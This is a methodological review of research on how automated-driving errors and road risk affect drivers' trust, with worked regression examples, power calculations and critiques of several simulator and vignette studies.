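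Heart rate shows that something happened but not how bad it was. Skin conductance may have the same weakness. He and colleagues mention a 1964 experiment in which skin responses were 50 times more frequent while people drove than while they sat quietly, yet had no relation to the traffic. The signals also differed in timing in the later study by He, Li and colleagues, where pupil changes came about 0.4 seconds before the reconstructed rise in perceived risk and heart rate changes came 2.5 seconds after it. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) found that using cameras to read emotions from drivers' faces did not reveal when they felt unsafe.

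Perello-March and colleagues estimated how much oxygen the blood in the front of the brain was carrying, using functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines infrared light through the forehead. Of 23 recruits, 18 gave usable data. Participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself for two minutes through suburbs and two through a busy city centre. Then a lorry slid sideways towards them at 60 mph, and the car swerved into a garden fence. Median perceived risk was 3 out of 7 for the ride and 5.5 for the accident. In several frontal regions, oxygen levels rose above the resting level when the car entered the city and again during the accident.

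These results show that people who had no driving to do still reacted to the traffic. They are weaker evidence that the scanner measured perceived risk. For the baseline, participants rested in a dark, silent room with a blank screen, so any lively street might have raised the signal. Heavy rain began in the city centre, so the effects of weather and traffic can't be separated, and all participants saw the scenes in the same order. The brain regions involved also respond to visual search and unpleasant emotion. Trust rose from 4.3 before the ride to 4.7 after the accident. Perello-March and colleagues suggest that their questionnaire measured general trust, which grew with familiarity and because the car had dealt with the lorry.

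### Can a simulator create risk at all?

People in simulators readily call events dangerous, but they may not feel any danger. The online participants were only watching videos, and their ratings still closely followed the vehicles' movements. Braking and bodily reactions are better evidence of felt danger because they don't rely on self-report, and the merging experiment produced some of both. Yet 18 of its 25 drivers never touched the brake, even though the worst merge left them on average only 0.14 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Some may have trusted the automation, and others may have remembered that they were in a laboratory.

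*Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) cites evidence that people respond similarly in real and simulated environments, but acknowledges that its participants might behave differently in an actual vehicle. In a simulator, a close merge may well feel riskier than a distant one, as it would on a road, while both feel less frightening than they would there. This is good enough for studying what raises perceived risk, but it is a more serious problem for testing whether risk moderates other effects, because the difference between the "low" and "high" conditions may be too small to matter. Finding no moderating effect in a simulator is therefore weak evidence that none exists on the road.

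Experimenters have tried three ways of raising the stakes. The first is money. A fine for crashing doesn't change the road or the car's sensors, so it makes a bad outcome worse without affecting the difficulty of the task or how competent the automation seems. But it can change behaviour without making drivers feel in danger. Suppose a glance at the touchscreen in the Michigan simulator finds one letter, worth a point, but carries a 5 per cent chance of an emergency stop. With a five-point penalty for the stop, the average loss is 0.25 points and the glance is worth taking. With a 25-point penalty, the average loss is 1.25 points and it isn't. Someone who cares only about the score will watch the road more in the second case.

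Bad weather feels more like real danger, but fog also makes the car harder to supervise and may make it look less capable. In one pair of videos by Ayoub and colleagues, the automation avoids a broken-down lorry in clear weather but fails to detect it in fog and crashes. The researchers had added fog and snow to the failure scenes for realism. They worried that viewers would take bad weather as a sign that the automation was about to fail, so they also put it in three of the successful scenes and told participants that failures could happen in any conditions. A viewer who becomes wary in fog after watching such videos may have learned that the sensors work less well in fog, rather than felt more danger from the road.

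Giving drivers worrying information does not change the drive itself. In Li and colleagues' second experiment, people could face the same traffic with different beliefs about the automation's reliability, so supervising the car was equally hard for each group. But a warning that the system is unreliable, like a run of false alarms, is about the automation's competence rather than the road. Such information may also work through emotion. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) notes that in earlier research, much of it on things like computer warnings, anxiety lowered trust more than confidence raised it. A warning that many drivers have crashed at the next bend would come closer to raising situational risk alone, although some drivers would still wonder whether the car could manage the bend.

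## What would it mean for risk to change the effect of an error?

Risk moderates the effect of an error if the same mistake costs drivers more trust on one road than on another. Checking this takes four average ratings, because the experimenter has to know how much drivers trusted the car with and without an error on each road. Here are some invented ones on the usual scale from 1 to 7:

| | No error | Error | Cost of the error |
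|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight road** | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| **Curvy road** | 5 | 3 | 2 |

One equation describes all four:

trust = b₀ + b₁·error + b₂·risk + b₃·(error × risk)

Here *error* is 1 if the car made a mistake and 0 if it didn't, and *risk* is 1 on the curvy road and 0 on the straight one. The trust rating on the straight road without an error is b₀ = 5.5. An error on the straight road lowers trust by one point (b₁ = −1), and the curvy road lowers it by half a point when there is no error (b₂ = −0.5). The last term applies only when an error happens on the curvy road. An error lowers trust by one point more there than on the straight road (b₃ = −1), and only this coefficient measures moderation. The rating after an error on the curvy road is therefore 5.5 − 1 − 0.5 − 1 = 3, as in the table.

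b₁ is the effect of an error on the straight road alone, though it is easy to misread as the effect of errors in general. Across both roads, the average effect of an error is −1.5 points. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gets the average directly by coding each variable as −0.5 and +0.5 instead of 0 and 1. With that coding, b₁ becomes −1.5, while b₃ is still −1.

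### Moderation, parallel lines and mediation

Now suppose that bends lower trust by one point and that an error lowers it by another point on either road. An error then takes ratings from 5.5 to 4.5 on the straight road and from 4.5 to 3.5 on the curvy one. The two lines on a graph would be parallel and b₃ would be zero, because risk lowers trust without moderating the effect of an error. A researcher might still write that risk "adds to" that effect, because the lowest rating comes from drivers who met an error on a bend.

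Real ratings can look much like this. For *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, 70 people watched videos of a self-driving car, one with errors and one without. Beforehand, some had heard that such cars crash often, some that they save lives, and some nothing. Errors lowered trust by 1.90 points after the alarming message and 1.86 after the reassuring one, so b₃, the difference between these effects, is about −0.04. However, the messages hadn't reliably changed how risky people found the drives, so the comparison barely tests whether perceived risk changes the effect of an error.

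In mediation, by contrast, risk is a step between the error and the loss of trust. A miss frightens the driver, and the fright lowers trust. This can happen on a single road. If a miss raises perceived risk by 1.5 points, and each point of perceived risk lowers trust by 0.4, the miss lowers trust by 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 points through perceived risk. If trust falls by one point in total, the other 0.4 must have another cause, perhaps that the driver now thinks less of the car's sensors.

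The researchers in the video experiment tested whether emotions mediated the effect of errors on trust. They estimated how much errors changed each emotion, then how strongly that emotion was associated with trust after controlling for errors. Errors lowered trust by 1.85 points, of which 0.87 went through lost confidence and 0.31 through anxiety. The estimate for confidence is hard to interpret because the measure included feeling "secure", which is close to trust, and people rated their emotions and their trust after the same video. Errors also raised perceived risk, from roughly 3.8 to 5.2 out of 7, so perceived risk could be a mediator too.

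Drivers' own risk ratings are hard to use as the moderator because an error can raise them. If an experimenter sorts drivers by how dangerous they said the drive was, many of those who met an error will be in the high-risk group because of the error. A better design sets the risk in advance by assigning each driver a road, and uses the ratings to check that drivers noticed the difference in risk.

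### Which link does risk change?

An error can lower a driver's trust, which can lead the driver to watch the road or switch the automation off. A driver who watches the road finds fewer letters on the touchscreen. Risk might change any of these links. Zhao and colleagues planned to test how errors affect trust and the letter-search score, while Petersen and colleagues examined the link from trust to reliance. *How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver behavior* (Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same Michigan group, examines the links from trust to behaviour separately for fog and for unreliable warnings.

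The link from trust to watching needs its own equation, with watching on the left and trust multiplied by risk on the right. Risk can moderate one link without moderating the other, and if it moderates both, the two effects can cancel out. Suppose, as before, that an error lowers trust by one point on a straight road and two on a curvy one. Suppose also that each lost point raises the share of time spent watching by six percentage points on the straight road but only three on the curvy one, where most drivers are watching anyway. The error then adds six percentage points on both roads, and an experimenter who recorded only errors and gaze would conclude that risk didn't change the effect of an error.

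The score on the non-driving task is even harder to interpret, because risk can lower it without changing trust. A driver on a winding road may look up from the task just to see where the road goes.

### Four rival predictions

Researchers have good arguments for expecting quite different things:

| Prediction | Reasoning | What the experimenter should find |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Drivers excuse a mistake on a hard road | b₃ above zero |
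| Amplification | A mistake there could kill them | b₃ below zero |
| Need | Drivers who see badly want help | Automation left on more, even when trust is low |
| Vigilance | Drivers who sense danger look up | More watching, even when trust is high |

Zhao and colleagues predicted leniency, reasoning that a straight road looks easier for the automation and a failure there is more disappointing. Some evidence from outside driving supports this. *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?* (Mishler, 2019) cites signal detection experiments by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson in which an automated aid lost more trust when it failed at tasks people found easy than when it failed at tasks they found hard.

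In those experiments the task was easy or hard for the person, but the Michigan argument is about what is easy for the automation. A bend is probably harder for both. Darkness may be harder only for the person because, as Mishler points out, an automated car has better tools for seeing in the dark. A driver who knows this has no reason to forgive the car for missing something at night. Mishler tried to test whether difficulty makes people more forgiving. Each of 122 students drove seven times, in either daylight or darkness, and met a critical hazard on the fourth drive. But the students didn't find the night drives harder, so the experiment couldn't answer the question.

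Risk could amplify the effect of an error because the error could do more harm. Zhao and colleagues expected misses to damage trust more than false alarms because a false alarm is a nuisance but a miss can cause a crash. By the same reasoning, a miss should damage trust more where a crash is more likely. Oddly, they applied this reasoning to the letter-search score and not to trust. They predicted that errors would lower the score more on curvy roads, especially misses, because misses make drivers watch the road. The two predictions are compatible if drivers can forgive the car and still watch it more closely.

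Leniency and amplification could also both be right, for different errors or different drivers. A false alarm and a miss on a bend are equally easy to excuse, but the false alarm does little harm and the miss might be fatal. If half the drivers are lenient and half are frightened, the average b₃ could be zero even though risk matters to all of them. When the group reported the experiment in Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues' (2020) *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust*, it had replaced the leniency prediction with a simpler one about b₂, that drivers would trust the car less on curvy roads.

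Need and vigilance are mainly predictions about how risk directly affects behaviour, but both also suggest that trust should matter less in danger. A driver who can barely see the road may keep the automation on without trusting it much, and a frightened driver may watch the road even in a car they trust completely. Petersen and colleagues expected need to outweigh vigilance in fog.

Drivers on real roads seem to use automation while staying ready to step in. Stapel and colleagues found that drivers used Level 2 support comfortably on curvy motorways and accepted that they had to monitor it. While using adaptive cruise control, drivers kept their feet on or above the pedals for about two-thirds of the time.

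### When is it worth watching?

A simple cost calculation shows why a sensible driver might both rely on the automation more and watch it more. Leave aside the legal duty to watch. Watching is worthwhile when

chance of a failure × harm > cost of watching

Say that a crash would cost the driver $100,000, and that watching the road for a ten-minute drive costs $2 in unread messages. If watching prevented every crash, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of one was above 2 in 100,000. Driving by hand means watching as well, and adds $1 of effort. The chances of a crash below are invented, and allow for the fact that people who watch still miss things:

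| | Crashes per 100,000 drives, clear | Total cost, clear | Crashes per 100,000 drives, fog | Total cost, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automation on, not watching** | 1 | **$1.00** | 10 | $10.00 |
| **Automation on, watching** | 0.1 | $2.10 | 1 | **$3.00** |
| **Driving by hand** | 0.2 | $3.20 | 5 | $8.00 |

In clear weather, this driver's cheapest choice is to leave the automation on and read messages. In fog, it is to leave the automation on and watch the road. Driving by hand instead would cost an extra $2.20 in clear weather and $5 in fog. Fog therefore gives the driver more reason both to keep the automation on and to watch the road. An experimenter would conclude that fog increased reliance if they counted disengagements, but that it reduced reliance if they recorded gaze.

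The answer depends on whether fog is worse for the driver's eyes or for the car's sensors. If fog impaired the sensors so badly that the car crashed ten times in 100,000 drives even with the driver watching, leaving the automation on would cost $12 and the driver should switch it off. The answer also depends on how much a watching driver can see. In Petersen and colleagues' simulator, a driver in clear weather could spot a stopped vehicle about six seconds before the warning, but in fog the warning came just before the vehicle appeared. Watching was therefore less useful in fog as a check on the warnings. With the costs above, watching in fog is still worthwhile if it prevents more than a fifth of the crashes.

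An error changes the calculation because it makes the driver think failures are more common. Suppose one miss triples the driver's estimate of every crash rate for the automation. On the clear road, the cost of not watching rises from $1 to $3, while the cost of watching rises only to $2.30, so the driver puts the phone away. In fog, the driver was already watching and continues to do so. The error changes behaviour only on the safe road, even though the driver's opinion of the car falls by the same proportion on both. If researchers measured only behaviour, they couldn't distinguish this from greater leniency towards the error in fog.

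### Why do interactions need so many drivers?

Statisticians call the effect measured by b₃ an interaction, and it is usually much harder to detect than the average effect of errors. To estimate the average effect, the experimenter compares one half of the ratings with the other half. To estimate the interaction, the experimenter has to compare four quarters, each of which is a noisier average, and the noise from all four adds up. If *N* drivers each give one rating, and ratings within a condition have a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors are:

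average effect: 2σ/√*N*

interaction: 4σ/√*N*

So the interaction has twice the uncertainty of the average effect, and it is often smaller. Gelman takes half the size of the average effect as a reasonable default. The ratio of effect to uncertainty is then a quarter as large, and because uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of *N*, the experiment needs 16 times as many people to detect the interaction as reliably as the average effect. An experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10 per cent chance of detecting such an interaction. When the result is significant, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

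In the invented example, the average effect is 1.5 points and the interaction is 1 point, so the experimenter needs nine times as many drivers to detect the interaction as to detect the average effect. If σ is 1.5 points, an 80 per cent chance of detection requires 32 drivers for the average effect and about 280 for the interaction.

Not everyone accepts that interactions are inherently hard to detect. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, from the MRC CBU, a cognition and brain research unit in Cambridge, uses simulations to show that an interaction is as easy to detect as a main effect when the two are equally large. The disagreement is mostly about what "equally large" means. The simulations use standardised coefficients, and equal coefficients correspond to an error that causes a two-point drop on a curvy road and no drop on a straight one. Gelman agrees that the same number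 of people is enough to detect either effect in that case, but nobody in the driving research expects errors on straight roads to be harmless.

What they do expect is an effect that is weaker on one road than on the other, and this is the hardest kind of interaction to find. Sommet and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, worked out the numbers for experiments in which each person is in only one condition. Schweizer and Köppel (2025), in *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, report them for an 80 per cent chance of success:

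| What the moderator does to a typical effect | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| Reverses it | 256 |
| Removes it | 1,024 |
| Weakens it | 5,575 |

The last figure is far higher than the 280 in the invented example because it assumes that the interaction is only a quarter or a fifth as large as a typical main effect in psychology. Experiments rarely come close to these numbers. Sommet and colleagues found that in 159 recent psychology studies, the median chance of detecting a typical interaction was 18 per cent. This may be why interactions replicate so badly. Schweizer and Köppel cite an analysis in which 8 of 41 interaction studies replicated, compared with 48 of 90 others.

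In driving experiments, the same person can drive on both roads. Comparing drivers with themselves removes the noise that arises because some people give high ratings to everything. Sommet and colleagues found that mixing repeated and separate conditions raised the chance of detecting an interaction by 75 per cent. Zhao and colleagues used such a design, with 20 drivers in each of four alarm conditions and everyone driving on both roads. If σ is again 1.5 and a driver's two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, comparing misses with no errors would give slightly more than a 50 per cent chance of detecting a one-point interaction, and less than a 20 per cent chance of detecting a half-point interaction.

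Researchers with too few drivers often test the effect of errors on each road separately, find it significant on only one, and conclude that the road matters. This inference is invalid. Simonsohn (2014), on the blog Data Colada, lists it among the reasons so many small interaction studies seem to have worked. Suppose errors lower scores by 1.0 point on the curvy road and 0.8 on the straight road, each with a standard error of 0.45. Only the first effect is significant by the usual test. But the difference between the two effects is 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.64, so there is no evidence that the effect of errors depends on the road.

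### Would the effect survive a different scale?

An interaction can also depend on how the experimenter measures the outcome, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100-kilometre drive. Increasing speed from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while increasing it from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The gain depends on the initial speed when it is measured in minutes, but not when it is measured in kilometres per hour.

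Trust ratings have the same weakness because nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 represents as much trust as the step from 5 to 6. In the invented example, an error lowered the rating from 5.5 to 4.5 on the straight road and from 5 to 3 on the curvy one. Perhaps people are reluctant to give high marks, so a small step near the top of the scale represents a large difference in trust. If ratings of 3, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 correspond to 0, 1, 2 and 3 units of felt trust, an error lowers trust by two units on both roads, from 3 to 1 on the straight road and from 2 to 0 on the curvy one. This conversion keeps the ratings in the same order but removes the moderation.

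The limits of the rating scale can also create an interaction. A driver who already rates the car 2 on a curvy road can lower the rating by only one point, however bad the error, while a driver who starts at 6 on a straight road can lower it by five. On average, drivers on curvy roads would then seem more lenient, even if both groups reacted equally strongly to the error.

Counting behaviour doesn't avoid the problem. If errors raise the number of takeovers per drive from one to three on a straight road and from six to ten on a curvy one, the increase is larger on the curvy road, but takeovers triple on the straight road and less than double on the curvy one. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, found the same kind of reversal in simulated data about a mentoring scheme to reduce quitting. The scheme cut quitting by 13.9 percentage points among on-site employees and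 3.4 among remote ones, but the relative reduction was larger among remote employees (76 per cent against 30). They advise researchers to say which scale matters for their question and why, and to report the results on the other scales too.

Wagenmakers and colleagues explain that an interaction is certain to survive rescaling only if the lines cross. For example, drivers might trust an error-free car more on a curvy road than on a straight one (5.5 versus 5), because they are grateful for the help, but trust it less there after a miss (3 versus 4). Stretching or squeezing the scale can't remove this interaction, because the order of the two roads has changed.

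## Do errors cost more trust when the road is risky?

A research group at the University of Michigan designed an experiment that could have answered this question. Zhao and colleagues predicted that drivers would be more lenient towards errors on curvy roads, but Azevedo-Sa and colleagues dropped that prediction when they reported the results. They instead tested whether drivers perceived more risk on curvy roads and whether higher perceived risk went with lower trust.

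### Four errors in twelve events

Eighty people aged 18 to 51 drove on both a straight and a curvy road while doing the letter search. Each drive contained 12 events that tested the car's obstacle warnings. In each drive, one group experienced no errors, another experienced four false alarms, a third experienced four misses, and the last experienced two of each. After every event, drivers rated how their trust had changed, from −2 for a significant decrease to 2 for a significant increase. They also rated trust, risk and workload in longer questionnaires.

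Trust at the end of a drive differed between the four groups and was lower after misses than after false alarms. Drivers perceived more risk on the curvy road, and higher perceived risk was associated with lower trust. All of these results had *p*-values below 0.001. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues don't report average trust scores, so it's unclear by how many points misses lowered trust.

The researchers also seem to have counted each driver twice. They report the test comparing the four groups as F(3, 156) = 23.33. The second number in parentheses should be the number of independent ratings minus the number of groups, or 76 with 80 drivers. To get 156, they must have entered 160 ratings, two from each driver, as if they came from 160 people. Someone who trusts cars in general will probably give high ratings on both roads, so a driver's second rating adds less information than a rating from another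 driver would.

The mistake probably doesn't matter much for this result. In the worst case, each driver gave the same rating twice, and the correct F would be about half as large, or 11.7, which is still very unlikely to arise by chance. The comparison of misses with false alarms, t(39) = 3.82, has a similar problem. The 39 degrees of freedom suggest a test for paired ratings, although different people experienced the two kinds of error. Allowing for double counting in the same way reduces t to about 2.7, with a *p*-value near 0.01.

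### The test that is missing

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues write in their abstract that risky roads strengthen the effects of errors. In the moderation equation, this means b₃ is negative. But they don't report a test of b₃ or the eight averages (four error conditions on two roads) that would let a reader calculate it. Their comparison of errors combines the two roads. In the discussion, they write only that perceived risk "adds to" the effects of false alarms and misses, which would also be true if b₃ were zero.

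Even the evidence that curvy roads lower trust is indirect. The researchers tested whether the road changed perceived risk and whether perceived risk was correlated with trust, but they do not report comparing trust between the two roads. Errors alone could produce a negative correlation between perceived risk and trust across the whole sample, even if curves had no effect on trust. Drivers who experienced four misses would tend to report more danger and less trust than drivers who experienced none.

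The researchers probably already have the data to test whether errors reduce trust more on risky roads. They used the pop-up question to record how trust changed after each error on each road, so they could compare the average drop after a miss on a bend with that after a miss on a straight. They mention analysing trust event by event as future work.

*A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports a smaller experiment at the University of Virginia, in which 19 students used a driving simulator with different types of alarm, including errors, and different weather. The researchers predicted that each factor would affect trust, but not that bad weather would change the effect of an alarm error.

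### Do misses always cost more than false alarms?

The Michigan result on error types contradicts some earlier work. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Chancey and colleagues in which false alarms affected trust more than misses did. One possible reason is that people notice false alarms more easily, because a false alarm interrupts whatever they are doing, while a miss may pass unnoticed if no harm follows.

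In the Michigan simulator, a miss was hard to ignore because drivers who didn't take control in time lost points for an emergency stop. The planned bonus was 0, 5, 15 or 35 dollars, so a few emergency stops could reduce a driver's bonus by 20 dollars. A false alarm took a few seconds away from the letter search. The larger loss of trust after misses may partly reflect the penalty the experimenters set for them.

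Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, also found that misses reduced trust more than false alarms did. Sixty people each made six simulated drives of about 18 minutes, with 15 events per drive. The automation handled 93, 80 or 60 per cent of the events correctly, making one, three or six errors per drive, and the errors in each drive were either all misses or all false alarms. Drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every event. Trust was lower with misses at 80 and 60 per cent reliability, but Chen and Liu report no such difference at 93 per cent, where a single error may be too few for its type to matter.

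Every drive was on the same three-lane road in daylight, so the experiment can't show whether a dangerous road changes how much a miss lowers trust. Half the drivers had to find a Q among 99 Os on a tablet, while the others just watched the drive. At the two lower levels of reliability, the drivers with the tablet trusted the car less. A driver looking at a tablet is more exposed to the car's mistakes, so this vulnerability could have amplified the effect of errors on trust. Chen and Liu prefer an explanation based on mental load, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

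*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports results that look similar but are much weaker evidence. Thirty people rode through 16 foggy trials, each ending at a junction where the car advised them to brake or go straight on. Average trust was 3.57 out of 5 in "false alarm" events and 3.46 in "miss" events. The researchers call the difference significant, but their reported F(1, 468) = 2.844 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.09. Their test, like the Michigan one, also treats repeated ratings from the same people as independent.

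The labels are also misleading, because an event kept its label even when the car's advice was correct. Participants with perfect automation never experienced an error of either kind, yet their trust was about 0.09 points higher in the "false alarm" events. The gap was 0.16 points in the group whose car was right 75 per cent of the time and 0.07 in the group whose car was right half the time. Differences between the junctions could explain gaps of this size. The paper also contains two conflicting descriptions of which events had a pedestrian.

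Misses therefore seem to reduce trust more than false alarms do in driving simulators, based mainly on the evidence from Michigan and from Chen and Liu. None of these papers reports testing whether the difference grows on a dangerous road.

### A failure costs more in a high-risk story

The clearest evidence that errors reduce trust more when risk is high comes from a study that used written stories rather than driving. In *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) asked 86 younger and 52 older adults to read eight short stories about a person using a self-driving car. The stories varied in whether the car succeeded or failed, whether the journey was low-risk or high-risk (fast or dense traffic), and whether the person had a physical impairment that made driving difficult. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they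 would trust the car in that situation.

The interaction between the car's reliability and the risk of the journey was highly significant, with F(1, 952) = 51.36. The paper doesn't list the average rating for each story, but the published coefficients make it possible to work them out:

trust = 4.870 + 0.432*s* − 1.652*r* − 0.810*i* + 1.496*sr* + 0.764*si* + 1.346*ri* − 1.365*sri*

This assumes that *s* is 1 if the car succeeds, *r* is 1 if the journey is high-risk and *i* is 1 if the person is impaired, and that each is otherwise 0. For example, an unimpaired person whose car fails on a high-risk journey gets 4.870 − 1.652 = 3.22. The other stories follow in the same way:

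| Story | Car succeeds | Car fails | Cost of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unimpaired person, low risk** | 5.30 | 4.87 | 0.43 |
| **Unimpaired person, high risk** | 5.15 | 3.22 | 1.93 |
| **Impaired person, low risk** | 5.26 | 4.06 | 1.20 |
| **Impaired person, high risk** | 5.08 | 3.75 | 1.33 |

On average across both kinds of person, a failure lowered trust by 0.81 points when the risk was low and by 1.63 points, about twice as much, when it was high.

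The calculation uses −1.365 for the last coefficient. The published table prints it as +1.365, but a minus sign must be missing. A positive coefficient would put the average rating for an impaired person whose car succeeds on a high-risk journey at 7.8, above the scale's maximum of 7. With a minus sign, the mean of the eight averages is 4.59, almost the same as the 4.58 that Rovira and colleagues report for all ratings. The same coefficient is also negative in their next model.

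High risk increased the loss of trust after a failure almost entirely in the stories about an unimpaired person, where it added 1.50 points. In the stories about an impaired person it added only 0.13, well within the range of chance. The F of 51.36 appears to test the unimpaired stories alone, since it is almost exactly (1.496/0.209)², the square of the coefficient divided by its standard error. A test of the average over both kinds of person would give an F of about 30, so the conclusion still holds, but the average effect is about half as large as the coefficient suggests.

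A failure may reduce trust only slightly when the person in the car can easily deal with it. That would explain why trust fell least, by 0.43 points, when the failure happened to an unimpaired person on an easy journey. Rovira and colleagues similarly speculate that an impaired driver couldn't make up for the car's failure. The explanation doesn't fit every result, though. An impaired person on a dangerous journey should be the least able to cope, yet trust fell less in that story than in the one with an unimpaired person on a dangerous journey.

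The written results contradict the coefficients in several places. Rovira and colleagues write that the car's reliability had no effect on trust in low-risk stories, although the coefficients show that errors lowered trust by 0.81 points. They write that trust was higher when the person was impaired, and a few paragraphs later that it was lower. In their summary, they write that trust after a failure falls only slightly with risk when the person is impaired, and in the next sentence that it falls significantly when the person is impaired. The second "impaired" should presumably be "unimpaired", which would match the table above. The averages of 0.81 and 1.63 don't depend on which group is labelled impaired.

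A different rating scale would probably not remove the interaction. For an unimpaired person, it would disappear only if the step from 5.15 to 5.30 represented as large a change in trust as the step from 3.22 to 4.87.

The bigger problem is that each combination had only one story, and the stories differed in more than risk. The researchers print two of them. In one, a woman chats on the phone while her car takes her five miles to the library without trouble. In the other, a woman with a broken foot is going home from the pharmacy with pain medication when her car fails to recognise that the road onto the interstate is closed. It drives through the closure, hits some cones and parks itself, and she has to call her husband. If the failures in the high-risk stories were generally more alarming than those in the low-risk stories, readers would have lost more trust in them even if they paid no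 attention to the traffic. A better test would describe the same failure on a low-risk road and a high-risk road, and repeat this with several failures so that the result didn't depend on any one of them.

The readers also faced no risk themselves, since they were judging a car that had failed someone else, and they knew how things turned out. Rovira and colleagues had expected older adults to trust the car more on risky journeys, because its benefits would be clearer to them, but the ratings didn't support this. Younger adults lost more trust than older ones when the car failed.

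### Warning people before the error

People may react less to an error if they already expect the car to be dangerous. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* partly tests this with a video experiment in which people first heard an alarming message, a reassuring one or none. The alarming message put the accident rate at 9.1 per million miles for self-driving cars, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. The reassuring one attributed 94 per cent of serious crashes to human error. In the video with errors, the car couldn't get through a construction zone, received wrong guidance from a remote support team and didn't clearly explain what was happening.

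Before seeing any driving, people who had heard the alarming message trusted self-driving cars less than people who had heard no message, and people who had heard the reassuring one trusted them more. After the videos, the message no longer predicted trust (*p* = 0.745). Errors lowered trust by 1.79 points among people who had heard no message, about as much as in the other two groups. The researchers write that the interaction was not significant, but report no statistic for it. With only about 23 people in each group, they could easily have missed a difference of half a point.

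They suggest that a warning might still soften the effect of errors on perceived risk:

| Message beforehand | Perceived risk without errors | Perceived risk with errors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3.86 | 5.40 | 1.54 |
| **Alarming** | 3.94 | 5.22 | 1.28 |
| **Reassuring** | 3.66 | 4.99 | 1.33 |

The increase was indeed smaller after the alarming message than after no message, but it was almost as small after the reassuring message, which gave people no warning. These differences are also no larger than chance would produce (interaction F = 0.28, *p* = 0.759).

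Heart rates provide a little more support. When the researchers divided the video with errors into ten-second segments, they found many in which the reassured group's heart rate was higher than the alarmed group's, possibly because the errors surprised them more. However, the reassured group's heart rate was also higher during part of the error-free video, where errors could not have been the cause. Averaged over each video, heart rate showed no interaction between message and errors (*p* = 0.847).

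Even a clear result would have applied only to internal risk, because the messages were about how often self-driving cars crash and everyone watched the same two journeys. The experiment suggests that the effect of a general warning about the technology fades once people see how a car performs, but it provides little evidence about risks such as bends or fog.

### Construction zones by day and by night

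Mishler came closer to varying the road alone, by comparing drives in daylight and darkness. On the fourth of seven drives, the hazard was a construction zone in the driver's lane. For some students, the car avoided it, and for others, it sounded three beeps about six seconds beforehand as a request to take over. For the rest, the car did nothing and would have driven into the construction zone. Mishler predicted that both the request and the failure would reduce trust more in daylight, when the task looked easier, than in darkness, and that this difference would be greater for the failure.

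But the students didn't rate driving at night as significantly harder (*p* = 0.251). Their difficulty ratings varied with the car's performance and were highest in the group whose car failed. Lighting had no significant effect on trust after the fourth drive, and the combined effect of drive, lighting and error type was not significant (*p* = 0.093).

The trust ratings could also have obscured an effect, because after every drive students rated the automation across all the drives so far. By the fourth drive they had seen three without errors, which may have weakened the effect of the construction zone on their ratings.

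Driving at night may also have made failures more harmful without feeling more difficult. When the car failed, 11 of 21 students crashed by day and 15 of 21 by night. That difference could easily be chance, but in any such experiment, if more people crash on the risky road, trust may fall further there because of the crashes, even if drivers would have forgiven the same near miss on either road. An experimenter can check this by comparing only drivers who avoided a crash, although on the riskier road those drivers may be more skilful or suspicious.

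The takeover request reduced trust about as much as the silent failure did. The two groups' ratings after the fourth drive didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.229), even though 98 per cent of the students who heard the request avoided a crash, compared with 38 per cent of those whose car failed silently. These students may have seen the request mainly as a sign that the car couldn't cope. Trust then rose slowly over the last three drives but didn't return to its earlier level. *The rise, fall, and repair of trust for automated driving systems* (Mishler and Chen, 2020), the conference version of the experiment, focuses on that pattern.

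### Silent failures in heavy traffic

A more recent simulator experiment found a significant interaction in the opposite direction from the one in the stories. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, analysed ratings from 50 people at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Each made four drives of about five minutes in a simulated Level 3 car, two in light traffic and two in heavy traffic. At some point in every drive, the car began following the vehicle ahead too closely. In half the drives the car displayed a visual warning to brake, and in the other half it gave none.

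After each drive, participants answered three questions about how well they understood the system, whether they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy it was. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| | Failure with a warning | Silent failure | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Light traffic** | 4.96 | 3.89 | 1.07 |
| **Heavy traffic** | 4.35 | 3.89 | 0.46 |

The missing warning therefore reduced trust less than half as much in heavy traffic as in light traffic, and the interaction was significant (*p* = 0.037). Drivers seem to have been more lenient in heavy traffic. They may have excused the car for following closely because human drivers often do the same in those conditions, or they may have been less likely to notice how closely it followed.

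Heavy traffic lowered trust only when there was a warning, from 4.96 to 4.35. Without a warning, trust was 3.89 in both light and heavy traffic. Correa-Jullian and colleagues interpret these numbers differently. They suggest that a warning partly makes up for the harm heavy traffic does to trust. They also write that silent failures in heavy traffic produced the lowest trust, although their table shows a tie with silent failures in light traffic.

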